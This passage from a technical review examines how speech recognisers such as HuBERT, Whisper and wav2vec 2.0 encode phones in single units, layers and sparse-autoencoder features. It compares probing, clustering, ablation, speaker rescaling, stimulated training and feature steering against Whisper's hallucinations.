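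Rotating a layer's activations cannot change the nearest-neighbour result, but it can greatly reduce the information in each node. The findings are therefore consistent with deeper layers encoding phones in directions that span many nodes, although narrower tuning could also explain them. The best node's AUC for each phone would help distinguish these explanations, because it would be near 1 if some nodes had become detectors and well below 1 if the information had spread across nodes.

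Nagamine and colleagues scored nodes by PSI, which can be high for a node that classifies single examples poorly. For example, a node's responses might average 0.6 for /t/ and 0.4 for /k/, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each. With a margin of 0.15, the node would count as more responsive to /t/ than to /k/. But if the responses are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the averages would classify only 63% of single examples correctly.

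The French network shows the same difference. When Pellegrini and Mouysset averaged the first convolutional layer's activity over 100 examples of each phone, the averages formed sensible phonetic groups. The voiceless stops lay together, close to the voiced stops, and most of the vowels formed another group. But when they clustered single examples from that layer, the clusters matched the phones about as poorly as clusters of the raw input did. Averaging had removed the variation between speakers and contexts that a recogniser has to handle.

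Data preparation also affected the whole-layer score. In the convolutional layers and the pooling layers that follow them, clusters matched phones significantly better after t-SNE, a nonlinear method that keeps similar examples close together. Principal component analysis, a linear method, did not help as much. In the fully connected layers, the choice of preparation method made little difference, and k-means, a simple clustering method, did as well as a more flexible one. A low score for a shallow layer may therefore mean that simple methods have trouble separating the phones, rather than that the layer lacks information about them.

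### A cluster score that rises before phonetic categories appear

In the letter recogniser, unit-level evidence of phonetic structure appears in much earlier layers than layer-level evidence. Krug and Stober found filters in layer 2 that together preferred the formants of /ae/, but they found clusters that matched phonetic categories only from layer 10.

For the layer analysis, they represented each phoneme by its profiles across all of a layer's filters. A clustering algorithm then merged similar profiles step by step into a tree. They cut the tree at five different distances and scored each set of clusters by its silhouette, which for one profile is

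$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here a is the average distance to the other profiles in the same cluster, and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for compact, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Each layer's result is the average score over all five cuts.

The phoneme score fell from the input to layer 5 and peaked at layer 9, but the clusters there were large and did not separate phonetic categories. The score dropped at layer 10, although recognisable categories appeared in the clusters from that layer onwards. Krug and Stober think the drop probably occurred because layers 10 and 11 have many more filters than the others, which changes how the distances are distributed.

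The peak at layer 9 is less puzzling because the silhouette measures only how close together the phonemes in a cluster are and how far they are from the nearest other cluster. The algorithm chooses the clusters, and they need not match phonetic categories. If the average distance is 1 within a cluster and 4 to the nearest other cluster, the silhouette is 0.75, whether the cluster contains three vowels or /ae/, /s/ and /m/. Krug and Stober therefore concluded that the score cannot show where phonetic categories emerge. They also inferred that similarity between phonemes is not the strongest influence on how the filters respond.

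The cluster score can fall even though layer 2 has filters for /ae/, because Euclidean distance gives every filter the same weight. Suppose two phonemes differ by 1 in each of five useful filters and, for reasons unrelated to phonetics, by 0.3 in each of 245 others. The five useful filters contribute 5 to the squared distance and the others contribute about 22, or 82% of the total. The clustering would mostly reflect the unrelated filters, whereas a linear probe could give them little or no weight.

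The fall in the score up to layer 5 is therefore not evidence that those layers lose phone information. A probe on the same network could have tested this, but Krug and Stober used only clustering. Their curve looks somewhat like the one for probe accuracy in DeepSpeech2, but they averaged over examples before computing the score, so it does not measure how easily one could distinguish a single [t] from a single [k].

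Within the deeper layers, their method produced better clusters for phonemes than for letters at every cut, although the network had learned to output letters. This supports the idea that a letter recogniser groups sounds before it outputs letters, whether or not single filters represent those groups.

### Agreement about the best layer

Lin and colleagues combined the two approaches. For each phone, they made a list that marked each unit 1 if it was active more often than chance and 0 otherwise. They then mapped these lists in two dimensions, keeping similar lists close together. Nasals fell near one another, and sounds such as [w] and [r] fell between the vowels and the other consonants. Because the lists record which particular units are active, rotating the layer would change them, unlike the output of a linear probe.

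The silhouette here measures how well the map separates chosen groups, so a high score indicates phonetic order. For vowels, voiced consonants and unvoiced consonants, the score was highest at layer 8 of MelHuBERT. Lin and colleagues describe their results as consistent with earlier layer-wise studies. *A Systematic Comparison of Phonetic Aware Techniques for Speech Enhancement* (2022) summarises one of these, in which HuBERT's developers clustered the activity of each layer and found that the clusters matched phones best in layers 5 to 8.

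The agreement is only approximate. HuBERT and MelHuBERT take different inputs, and separating three broad classes is easier than separating individual phones. Every MelHuBERT layer also grouped the phones well, so layer 8 does not mark a sharp transition.

The best layer can also change during training. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* reports that a linear phoneme probe did best on layer 5 after 250,000 training steps, but on layer 9 after 500,000 and 650,000. A difference of three or four layers between two studies could therefore come from the length of training rather than from whether they examined units or whole layers.

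For gender, the number of tuned units in a layer does not closely follow how well that layer separates the groups. MelHuBERT's first two layers and its last layer all separated women from men clearly, but Lin and colleagues found far fewer property-linked units in the last layer than in the early layers. They suggest that the number of units needed may depend on how accessible the information is.

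Unit rankings and layer probes also suggest different distributions of gender information across the layers of the self-supervised transformers. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer and could extract gender throughout their networks, most clearly near the top. Their ranking of single units looks much more concentrated in the upper layers. In the large transformer, about 863 of the 921 top gender units are in the last four layers, and only about 58 are in the first eight.

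This happened partly because the ranking came from one probe trained on all twelve layers together. If an upper layer contains the same gender information in a cleaner form, the lower layer's version improves the probe's predictions very little. The lower units can then get small weights even if they contain substantial information about gender.

### Why large probe weights can mislead

Correlated units cause similar problems within a single layer. If two classes have normally distributed activity with the same covariance matrix Σ, the weights of the best linear probe are proportional to

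$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the lists of average unit values for the two classes. If the units are uncorrelated and equally variable, the weights simply follow the differences in averages. Otherwise, each weight also depends on the other units. The table shows two cases in which both units have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each class.

| Difference in averages, unit A | Difference in averages, unit B | Weight of A | Weight of B |
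|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.78 | −2.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, unit B responds identically to both classes, so its AUC is 0.5. The probe still gives it a large weight, because A and B share variation unrelated to the classes, and subtracting B from A removes it. If the classes were [s] and [sh], for example, B might track loudness. In the bottom row, B has an AUC of about 0.71 and would pass many tests of selectivity, but its weight is zero because it adds no information about the classes beyond A.

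A similar mismatch can occur with whole layers. The speech enhancement study fed HuBERT's activity into a system that removes noise from recordings. The layers that helped most on their own were mostly those with the best phone scores. But when the system learned a weighted average of all the layers, the weights followed a different pattern.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested how well probe weights identify informative units. They worked on multilingual text models, not speech networks, and tried to predict grammatical properties such as tense and gender from 768 units per layer. One ranking used the weights of a linear probe, as Chowdhury and colleagues did. Another added units one at a time according to how much they helped a classifier that assumes normally distributed activity. A third ranking used no classifier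 and ordered the units by the difference between their class averages:

$$r_n = \sum_{z,z'} |q_n(z) - q_n(z')|$$

Here q_n(z) is the average value of unit n for words with property value z, such as past tense.

Researchers had often judged a ranking of units by the accuracy of the same classifier that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov instead tested each ranking with both classifiers, in 156 combinations of language, property and layer. With small sets of units, the linear probe did better on the units chosen by the other classifier than on those with its own largest weights, and its own ranking was better only for larger sets. Probe weights are therefore reasonable for choosing a large group of units but poor for finding the few best ones.

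The choice of classifier could also matter more than the ranking. In some combinations, the classifier that assumes normal distributions was more accurate with randomly chosen units, or even with the lowest-ranked units, than the linear probe was with its top units. It was also better at memorising random labels, which probably explains part of its advantage.

Chowdhury and colleagues' results for Arabic dialects show how a fixed probe can exaggerate the importance of the top-ranked units. When they kept only a fifth of the dialect network's units, the original probe's accuracy was 52.75% with the top units and 34.01% with random ones. New probes trained on a quarter of the units reached 55.43% with the top units and 50.32% with random ones. The gap shrank from almost 19 percentage points to about five, although the slightly larger sets may account for a little of this.

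Antverg and Belinkov were also concerned that a probe can use information the model ignores. They changed selected units and recorded which words the model predicted. For Spanish gender, they took the 50 units in layer 2 with the largest differences in averages and moved their values towards the opposite gender. The model then predicted the same word with the wrong gender in 37% of cases and made some kind of error in 49%. Setting those units to zero caused errors in only 1% of cases.

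The units with the largest differences in averages usually affected the model's predictions more than those ranked highest by either probe, although they were less useful to the probes. The rankings overlapped somewhat, so probe weights are of some use as a guide, but the units that best predict a property are not necessarily the ones the model relies on.

### The best single unit and the whole layer

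The simplest comparison would report, for each phone, the AUC of the best single unit and of a probe on the whole layer. No study of a speech recogniser appears to have done this systematically. Accuracy would be a poor substitute for AUC, because for a phone that makes up 2.5% of the frames, a unit that never fired would be right about 97.5% of the time.

*AudioSAE* comes close to this comparison with a test on HuBERT, a self-supervised model, using recordings of five speakers saying the names of English letters. One or two top-ranked units were enough to distinguish one vowel from the rest, both among HuBERT's original units and among the features learned by a sparse autoencoder. This is surprisingly strong evidence for informative single units in a part of the network where there is little reason to expect them. However, the task was easy, with few speakers and no running speech, and picking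 the best of hundreds of units makes it more likely that the chosen unit does well by chance.

Even if a single unit matched the whole layer, the code could still be redundant, like the one for gender. In the same experiment, a classifier almost completely lost the ability to recognise "A" only after the researchers deleted 1,152 of the 6,144 learned features, or about 19%. It still recognised the other vowels well until they had deleted over 27%.

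*AudioSAE* also includes a phoneme test on running speech, with much higher scores than the usual frame-level probes. The researchers gave a feature a phoneme label if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames in which the feature was active. They counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. Accuracy at the last encoder layer was 92% for Whisper small and 89% for HuBERT.

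This scoring is lenient because an average of 50 features are active at each time step, and they can carry different labels. If ten of them had ten different labels chosen at random from 40 phonemes, one of the labels would be right 25% of the time. A probe must choose one phoneme for each frame, so the 92% is not comparable with ordinary probe accuracy.

*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a better design for comparing a single feature with a layer, although its model produces speech rather than recognising it. The researchers trained one probe to detect laughter, emotion or accent from the model's original activity, and another to do so from only the best learned feature. If the single feature has a high AUC, it carries most of the information that separates the classes. A similar test on Whisper could use phones and also include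 the original units.

Speaker labels would need particular care in such a test. In the accent experiment, all the Welsh recordings came from one person and all the New Zealand recordings came from another. A feature that appeared to detect the Welsh accent perfectly might just be responding to that person's voice.

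## What happens when selective units or features are changed

A hidden unit could respond to every [s] and to nothing else without affecting a single transcript. Each unit k in the next layer receives a weighted sum of the outputs below it. If h_j is the output of unit j and w_kj is the weight on the connection, setting unit j to zero changes that sum by

$$\Delta z_k = -\,w_{kj}\,h_j$$

A selectivity score depends only on unit j's activation, h_j, so the unit can have an AUC of 1 for [s] and still have no effect on the output if all its outgoing weights are zero. A probe can't show whether the recogniser uses the unit either, because it applies newly trained weights to the layer instead of the recogniser's own. To find out whether recognition depends on a unit, an experimenter has to change the unit inside the recogniser, run the later layers with their original weights, and count the errors.

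In its vowel test on HuBERT, *AudioSAE* deleted learned features step by step and trained a new probe classifier on the remaining features after each deletion. This differs from deleting features inside the model, because HuBERT itself never ran without them.

Deleting a unit or feature can harm the recogniser without harming a probe, or the reverse. Suppose two units carry the same information about [s], but the recogniser uses only the first. After the first unit is deleted, a retrained probe can detect [s] from the second unit just as accurately, while the recogniser starts to miss [s]. Krishnan and colleagues found the reverse for gender in wav2vec 2.0. When they erased the information that linear probes need to detect gender, the word error rate hardly changed.

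### Selective units in image classifiers

The best-known test of whether selective units matter comes from image recognition. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues set one unit or filter at a time to zero in three image classifiers and compared the resulting rise in test loss with each unit's class selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to raise the loss less. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective filters mattered no more than unselective ones.

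Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network. However, averaging the damage over all classes makes selective units look less important. If a unit is active only for pictures of one class in ten, setting it to zero changes nothing for the other nine.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a unit affected accuracy on each class. In a network that recognised 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Together, these two losses lower the average over 365 classes by just 0.1 points. Removing any one of more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.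 A unit's selectivity was a good predictor of its largest class loss but, as Morcos and colleagues had found, a poor predictor of the loss in overall accuracy.

Some class out of 365 will always do worse by chance, so the largest loss somewhat exaggerates a unit's importance. But the damaged classes matched the pictures that most activated the unit, which chance would not explain. Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. They chose these units by how much their removal hurt the class, so the result shows that a class can depend on a small set of units, but not that selectivity would identify the set.

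In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) objected to single-unit ablation altogether. If a network holds two copies of something important, removing either copy does little, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that it is unimportant. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) mentions a study in which selectivity looked useless when units were removed one at a time but mildly beneficial when many were removed together. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units.

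To test that, Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity of all units, μ_SI, to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat y_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. In one network, discouraging selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2%. In another, training could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and nearly to zero with a drop in accuracy of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. Discouraging selectivity in single units also reduced it in directions that combine several units, which suggests that training had not merely rotated it into those directions.

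An image classifier can evidently perform well without class-selective units, but an ordinary classifier that has them may still use them, as the bed unit suggests. None of these networks processed speech, and Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity for whole classes, not for features that several classes share. Many of the tuned units in speech networks respond to a phonetic feature such as a complete closure of the airflow, so the 2018 result applies to them only loosely.

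### An ablation scored phone by phone

None of the studies of phone-tuned units described so far reports removing those units from a recogniser and counting errors for each phone, though such a study may exist. In the closest experiment, Lin and colleagues removed units associated with male or female speakers from a self-supervised model fine-tuned to identify speakers, which mainly harmed identification of speakers of the targeted gender.

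An overall error rate would hide most of the effect, as it did for the bed unit. Suppose a recogniser gets 10% of phones wrong, and removing one unit triples the errors on a phone that makes up 2.5% of speech. The overall error rate rises only to 10.5%.

A better experiment would rank the units for each phone p by AUC on one group of speakers, then remove the best one, two, five, ten and so on and test the recogniser on other speakers. After each removal, the experimenter would calculate the change in the error rate E for every phone q:

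$$D_{pq} = E_q(\text{units for } p \text{ removed}) - E_q(\text{intact network})$$

The pattern of these changes would distinguish between the main possibilities. The figures below are invented, and give the changes in percentage points after removing the five units with the highest AUC for [s].

| How the recogniser represents [s] | [s] | [z] and [sh] | [m] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few units dedicated to [s] | +30 | +2 | +1 |
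| A few units for fricatives in general | +20 | +18 | +1 |
| A pattern across the whole layer | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Redundant [s] units would also produce the third pattern at first, so the experimenter would need to keep removing units until the errors rose. The comparison sets should be random units with average activity and outgoing weights similar to those of the chosen units. Otherwise, removing the chosen units might cause more errors just because their outputs are larger.

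It would also help to remove a direction. If v is the direction that a linear probe uses for [s], scaled to length 1, the experimenter can replace the layer's activity h with

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

If this badly damages recognition of [s] but removing the best few units does not, the recogniser relies on information about [s] that does not correspond to individual units. Researchers could run the same test on learned features, such as the one Reid found for "p" in Whisper.

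The effect of changing a unit can depend on the replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found that setting filters to zero in the CIFAR-10 networks did less damage than setting them to their average values. A value that a unit rarely takes might disturb later layers even if they do not use the unit's information.

End-to-end recognisers are also harder to test because they learn which words are likely. A recogniser that had lost all information about [s] might still write "soup" after "a bowl of". Testing it on isolated words such as "sip" and "ship", or on nonsense syllables, would force it to rely on the sound. An acoustic model would be easier to test because it scores phones directly.

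### Rescaling units for each speaker

Speech engineers have been changing hidden units for practical reasons for years. Swietojanski, Li and Renals (2016), in *Learning Hidden Unit Contributions for Unsupervised Acoustic Model Adaptation*, adapted acoustic models to individual speakers by multiplying each unit's output by a factor learned for that speaker:

$$h_j^{(s)} = \xi\!\left(r_j^{(s)}\right)\,\psi\!\left(w_j^\top x + b_j\right)$$

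Here ψ(w_j·x + b_j) is the usual output of unit j, given the input x from the layer below. The number r is specific to speaker s, and the function ξ, such as an exponential, keeps the factor positive. All the ordinary weights stay fixed. Most of the networks had six hidden layers of 2,048 units, so each speaker required 12,288 factors. The recogniser first transcribed the speaker without adaptation, and training then adjusted the factors to fit that transcript, including any errors, so no correct transcript was needed.

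| Test recordings | Word error rate, unadapted | Word error rate, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| TED talks, 2010 set | 15.0% | 12.7% |
| TED talks, 2013 set | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| AMI meetings | 29.1% | 27.1% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 21.7% | 20.7% |

Factors learned from just ten seconds of speech lowered the error rate by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. The factors also worked across different recordings of the same person. In a convolutional network tested on meetings, the error rate was 25.4% with factors learned once for each person and reused, 25.3% with factors learned afresh, and 27.1% without adaptation. The factors must therefore capture something lasting about the person's voice, or perhaps about how it was recorded.

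These results show that the best balance between units differs between speakers, but not that any unit is specific to a speaker. Suppose a unit for [s] normally outputs 0.9 during an [s] but only 0.5 when Anna says it, because of her accent. A factor of 1.8 for Anna restores the output to 0.9. The unit then has a large Anna-specific factor, even though it is tuned to a phone and responds less to Anna than to other speakers.

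We also can't tell from a lower error rate how many of the 12,288 factors matter, because the gain could come from large changes to a few units or small changes to thousands. Adapting the lowest layer alone brought the biggest single improvement, and each further layer added a little. Swietojanski and colleagues used the same method to adapt networks to noisy surroundings, so differences between speakers aren't the only reason to rescale units.

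In a variant, they also learned separate factors for each speaker during the original training. On the 2013 talks, this lowered the adapted error rate from 19.1% to 18.0%, while the unadapted rate stayed at about 22%. Training can thus produce units better suited to rescaling by speaker, whether or not any of them prefer particular speakers.

### Training units into phone regions

Stimulated training, which Tan, Sim and Gales (2015), in *Improving the interpretability of deep neural networks with stimulated learning*, proposed, builds phone tuning into an acoustic model on purpose. Wu, Karanasou and colleagues (2016), in *Stimulated Deep Neural Network for Speech Recognition*, arranged each layer's 1,024 units in a 32-by-32 grid. They gave every phone a position on the grid, using t-SNE to place phones with similar average sound close together. When the current frame belongs to phone p, the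 target for the unit at position s_i is

$$g_i = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert s_i - s_p\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\lVert s_j - s_p\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}$$

so units near the phone's position should be the most active. The method compares this target with each unit's actual share of the layer's activity, weighted by the unit's influence on the next layer:

$$\bar h_i = \frac{h_i\,\beta_i}{\sum_j h_j\,\beta_j}, \qquad \beta_i = \sqrt{\sum_k w_{ik}^2}$$

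The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over frames and summed over layers. Training minimises the usual loss plus η times this penalty:

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_l \sum_i g_i \log\frac{g_i}{\bar h_i}$$

If two units have target shares of 0.8 and 0.2 but actual shares of 0.5 each, the penalty is 0.19. It falls to zero when the shares match the target. The factor β ties the phone regions to what the next layer receives, which an ordinary selectivity score doesn't include.

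The penalty lowered the word error rate from 12.7% to 11.9% on one set of American news broadcasts and from 10.7% to 10.3% on another. The researchers had tuned η on the first set, so the smaller gain on the second is the fairer estimate of the penalty's effect.

Wu, Gales and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Interpretability and Regularisation in Deep Learning*, added a useful control. It required each unit to behave like its neighbours on the grid but didn't assign the regions to phones. They also tried phone regions with a different measure of mismatch, cosine similarity. These are their word error rates on the same broadcasts, with a slightly better baseline on the first set:

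| Training | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| Smooth grid without phones | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Phone regions, cosine similarity | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| Phone regions, Kullback–Leibler divergence | 11.9% | 10.3% |

Phone regions gave the best result on only one of the two measures. On a smaller collection of newspaper text read aloud, the three methods were within 0.1 points of one another. In Javanese, where the researchers defined the regions by letters instead of phones, the error rate fell from 58.2% to 57.2%. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from imposing some order on the layer, which reduces overfitting, rather than from phones in particular.

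Stimulated training encourages overlapping groups of units that respond to similar phones, whereas the selectivity term in Leavitt and Morcos's image study pushed every unit towards a single class. This may explain why their finding that encouraging selectivity did harm seems to contradict this result. The regions in stimulated training are very broad. At the best setting, about 322 of the 1,024 units lie within one standard deviation of a phone's position, so with 46 phones, an average unit could be that close to as many as 14 of them. A stronger penalty did harm in speech too, where raising η from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the error rate on the newspaper text from 9.7% to 10.6%.

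The grid also made speaker adaptation easier. In the 2016 study, Wu and colleagues learned rescaling factors from single utterances of about 11 seconds and encouraged neighbouring units to have similar adapted outputs. This lowered the error rate on the first set of broadcasts from 11.6% to 11.4% in the stimulated network, but raised it from 12.4% to 12.8% in an ordinary network, where neighbouring units have nothing in common. Units that respond to similar phones apparently need similar corrections for a new voice, which fits the idea that speaker adaptation mostly adjusts phone-related units.

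The phone-by-phone ablation would be convenient to try in a stimulated network, because the experimenter would know in advance where to find the units for [s]. But even a clear result might not apply to an ordinary recogniser, which isn't built to have phone regions.

### How stable and how removable learned features are

A sparse autoencoder offers an alternative to the network's own units. Before treating its features as parts of the recogniser, one should check whether a second autoencoder would find the same ones. *AudioSAE* reports this test for HuBERT. The researchers trained two autoencoders on the same activity from different random starting values, each with 6,144 features, and compared the sets of frames A and B in which two features were active:

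$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A feature counted as recurring if some feature in the other autoencoder had an IoU above 0.5 with it. Two features that are each active in 100 frames must share at least 67 of them to meet this threshold.

| HuBERT layer | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features that recurred, on speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |

The paper's main figure of over 50% applies only to the upper layers. At the last layer, it fell to 30% when the researchers compared the features on sound effects instead of speech. Only about 3% of the last-layer features in HuBERT had a match in Whisper. A feature that seems to represent a phone may therefore reflect the particular run of the autoencoder as much as the speech model, unless it recurs in other runs.

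The abstract of *AudioSAE* also states that erasing a concept takes 19 to 27% of the features. In the vowel experiment, the classifier lost "A" at 19% and began to fail on the other vowels at 27%. Only the fairly narrow gap between these points is evidence that some features are specific to "A".

The percentages come from the classifier without a penalty on large weights, which stayed accurate much longer than the one with a penalty. The researchers preferred it because it can use any information that remains, but they acknowledged that it was numerically unstable because there were more features than training examples. All these figures measure what a classifier can recover, so they can't show how many features HuBERT, or a recogniser built on it, needs to process an "A".

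### Steering Whisper away from imaginary speech

Whisper often produces fluent text for recordings that contain no speech, such as traffic noise. *AudioSAE* changed features inside a working recogniser, Whisper small. It first trained a classifier to predict from the learned features when the model would mistake noise for speech, and selected the features with the largest weights. It then shifted each of these features by an amount α, in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, and passed the reconstructed activity on to the rest of the network. A false detection was a clip without speech to which Whisper gave a no-speech probability below 0.5. The table gives false detection rates averaged over three collections of noise.

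| Change to Whisper small | False detections | Word error rate on speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 5.1% |
| Autoencoder inserted, nothing shifted | 0.30 | 5.2% |
| Shift along one direction in the original activity | 0.22 | 5.3% |
| 10 features, α = 3 | 0.19 | 5.4% |
| 100 features, α = 1 | 0.11 | 5.5% |
| 100 features, α = 3 | 0.01 | 98.4% |

The reported 70% reduction is the drop from 0.37 to 0.11, but the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activity had already lowered the rate to 0.30 before any features were shifted. Measured from 0.30, the reduction is a little over 60%. Shifting the activity along a single direction, the difference between the average activity for noise that Whisper falsely detected as speech and noise that it did not, worked nearly as well as shifting ten features. The strongest setting, in the last row of the table, stopped almost all false detections by ruining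 the transcripts, which is why the error rate on real speech is essential.

In June 2026, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* extended this work to a larger model and to Chinese. The steering rule scales each shift by the feature's average activity z̄:

$$z' = z + \alpha\, s \odot \bar z$$

where s is −1 or 1 for the chosen features, depending on the sign of their weights, and 0 for the rest. The hallucination rate is the share of non-speech clips that get past Whisper's built-in filters.

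| | Whisper small | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features shifted | 25 in the last encoder layer | 10 in each of two layers |
| Hallucination rate | 72.63% → 14.11% | 86.88% → 27.33% |
| Word error rate, clean English | 3.50% → 4.45% | 2.11% → 3.70% |
| Character error rate, Chinese (FLEURS) | 21.96% → 79.01% | 9.29% → 59.92% |

The large effect of so few features strongly suggests that the relevant signal has a compact form. In this study, they also did much better than a single direction in the original activity, which lowered the rate in large-v3 only to 82.37%. But Chinese transcription collapsed, so the chosen features are not purely about hallucination, or the autoencoder distorts other information that Whisper needs. The researchers partly attributed the collapse to the autoencoder, which had never been trained on Chinese and raised the Chinese error rate even without steering.

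Unlike ablation, steering adds several times a feature's average activity, whether or not the feature was active at that moment, so it can push Whisper into a state the model would seldom reach by itself. Successful steering shows that a few features are enough to control the behaviour, but not that Whisper normally depends on them. The researchers also tried multiplying the features' activity, which leaves inactive features at zero. In Whisper small, multiplying small sets of features reduced hallucinations less than adding did.

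Changing the decoder can also reduce hallucinations. An earlier method, Calm-Whisper, switches off a few attention heads in the decoder of large-v3. On a collection of city sounds, it lowered the hallucination rate from 95.98% to 24.10%. Shifting ten features in the last encoder layer instead lowered the rate to 30.68%, and shifting ten in each of two encoder layers lowered it to 19.88%.
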